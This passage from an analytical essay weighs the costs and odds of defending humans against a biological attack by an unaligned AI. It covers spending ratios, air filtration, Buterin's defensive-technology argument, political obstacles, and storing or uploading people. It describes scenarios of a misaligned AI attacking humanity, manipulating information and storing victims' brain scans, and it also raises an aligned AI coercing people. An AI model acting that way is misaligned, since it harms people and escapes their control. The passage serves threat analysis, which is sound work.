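Controlling a large majority of the world's resources would not keep humans safe at every ratio of defensive to offensive spending. In Snyder-Beattie's smallpox example, the defender spent about 10,000 times as much as the attacker. At that ratio, an AI with 1% of the world's resources could force the human side to spend 10% of its output on defense by spending a thousandth of its own on attacks. This is the best argument for general barriers, which replace a cost the attacker controls with a fixed one.

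### The chance that a defense fails

Saving money on defense isn't worthwhile if it allows a catastrophe. If the risk of a successful attack is 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 20 years is 0.99^20, or about 82%. That chance is about 98% if the yearly risk is 0.1%, and 36% if it is 5%.

The expected share of resources is the chance of survival multiplied by the share held at the end. The next table assumes that a successful attack means losing everything and that defense takes a constant share of output. The pairings of cost and risk are invented, because nobody has measured how much safety each extra dollar buys.

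| Defense burden | Yearly risk | Expected share, starting at 99% | Expected share, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 1% | 81% | 40% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 97% | 42% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 95% | 23% |

A side with a large lead should spend heavily on safety. Raising the burden from 0.6% to 20% reduces its share of resources by about two percentage points, and cutting the risk tenfold is worth far more than that. If the two sides are equal, a 5% burden is barely worthwhile, and a 20% burden is ruinous even though the safety measures work.

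The yearly risk probably would not be constant. The danger might be greatest in the few years after an unaligned AI stops needing human workers and before the human side has finished its defenses. In that case, spending early would matter more than the average burden over 20 years.

### Buterin's argument that defenders would also have advanced AI

The bill is calculated at today's prices, but the attack might come when AI has made both weapons and defenses much cheaper. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin criticizes the scenario for giving the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely changes. Scientists in the scenario can cure cancer and even aging by 2029, and this is partly why Buterin expects that a rival AI could equip the world's buildings in time.

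The amount of equipment needed supports his argument. Cleaning the air in 75 cubic meters of indoor space per person 2.5 times an hour would take about 1.25 billion of the homemade units that Patel and colleagues describe. Factories already make roughly that many smartphones every year.

Buterin estimates that several defenses together could cut the spread of airborne disease 10- to 20-fold. Cleaner air would cut it 4-fold, telling people immediately that they are infected would cut it 3-fold, and strengthening the immune system would cut it 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. If each person with measles would otherwise infect 15 others, this would lower that number to about 0.8, and the outbreak would shrink.

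The estimate's fourfold cut from clean air is optimistic because it requires blocking 75% of transmission, the top of the range that Founders Pledge gives for germicidal light. At the bottom of that range, 30%, the combined reduction would be only about sixfold. Each person with measles would still infect more than two others, so respirators would have to make up the difference.

Buterin expects a biological war to harm people, but he argues that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already held a strong position from attacking. He concedes that these defenses do not cover mirror life or tiny armed drones, though he doubts that either could deliver the sudden, complete victory in the scenario.

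### Time, consent and politics

Buterin acknowledges that many of his measures are unrealistic on a short timeline. Patel and colleagues allow up to a year for an emergency purchase of respirators for vital workers, and three to five years to buy them at normal prices. A grain reserve could take a decade to fill. An AI could shorten these times by using many robots, but it would first have to build them, and an attacker might strike before it finished.

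People would also have to accept the equipment and the rules that come with it. Continuous testing would reveal who was ill, and possibly where they had been. Patel and colleagues note that using leftover medical samples to look for new diseases may require informed consent. The US military keeps recruits' blood samples indefinitely and can use them for research without asking, but few civilians would want to be treated the same way.

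If a fifth of people declined all three of Buterin's measures and passed on disease as easily as before, the overall reduction in transmission would drop from 18-fold to about fourfold, and each person with measles would infect nearly four others. An aligned AI could force people to comply, but then it would no longer be acting as they wanted.

The politics may be even harder. Patel and colleagues assume that officials act quickly and the public widely cooperates, to test whether the equipment would work. In practice, the US federal government releases supplies from the national stockpile when states ask for them, and each state decides who receives them. Reserving respirators for vital workers would require a new law or an executive order.

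Funding is also uncertain. ASPR reports that Congress has never provided enough to meet all the requirements for medical countermeasures. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that the agencies asked for more in July 2026, during an Ebola outbreak in Africa and amid widespread criticism of deep cuts to preparedness. Prashant Yadav, a medical supply specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that the budget lacked a cohesive plan and that responsibility was spread across too many agencies.

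Buterin names three political and technical conditions of his own. Local authorities, rather than one dominant AI, must control physical security. The dominant AI must be unable to hack all their defenses at once. It must also not have enough control over information to persuade people that they have nothing to defend against. He thinks strong computer security is achievable, and that people could use their own AI systems to resist manipulation. Both depend on rival systems staying close to the leading AI, and Kokotajlo doubted they would.

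These objections make it less likely that anyone will install filters in time, but they do not change the price of a filter. The 0.6% burden is therefore best read as the cost of a defense that people have agreed to and finished building.

### Reducing what needs protection

Most of the cost comes from people's need to breathe, eat and drink. Without these needs, an aligned AI could defend people much as it defends its own machines. Every known way of removing them would require people to give up something they care about.

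Christiano considered storing humans and reviving them later. He thought this extreme option was workable, but expected most people to be very unhappy with it. The closest existing practice is cryonics, in which companies freeze people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, though nobody has yet been revived. One American provider charges at least $28,000 per person. At that price, storing eight billion people would cost $224 trillion, or nearly two years of world output. Large-scale storage should cost much less, and storing 10,000 people would cost $280 million even at that price.

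People in storage would need no food factories or clean air, but they would still need guards, cooling and somebody to wake them. They would lose years of their lives, and perhaps all their remaining years if revival failed. They would also give up control, because the AI would have to fight the whole conflict with nobody to correct it. Storage would be little comfort if the wrong side controlled it. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned AI stores scans of its victims' brains for possible revival.

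A less drastic option is to alter bodies so that pathogens cannot harm them. Buterin imagines microscopic filters in the nose and lungs, and a wearable device that makes and injects protection against each new infection. People could live their ordinary lives and go outdoors, though they would still need food and water. They would also have to accept medical changes that nobody had tested for long. Their safety would depend on software, so an attacker who could not make a virus spread might try to take over the wearable device instead.

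Buterin also mentions replacing the body, by copying a person's mind into a computer that controls a robot and keeping backups elsewhere, even on Mars. He treats this as perhaps the only option that would keep a biological war from being extremely dangerous. It would remove the asymmetry between A and B, since both sides would then consist of machines. Growing one person's food under lamps takes a steady 5.6 kilowatts at 2% efficiency. A robot body might use less electricity, although nobody knows how much computing a human mind would need.

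Scientists cannot copy a human mind, and philosophers disagree about whether a copy would be the same person or a new one who remembers being the original. If the copy is a new person, replacing everyone's body would kill the people it was meant to save. Copied people would also be open to attacks that no biological virus can carry out, because an opponent who broke into the computer could read, duplicate or edit them. Christiano considered manipulation a harder problem than physical attack, and storing minds as software would make it harder still.
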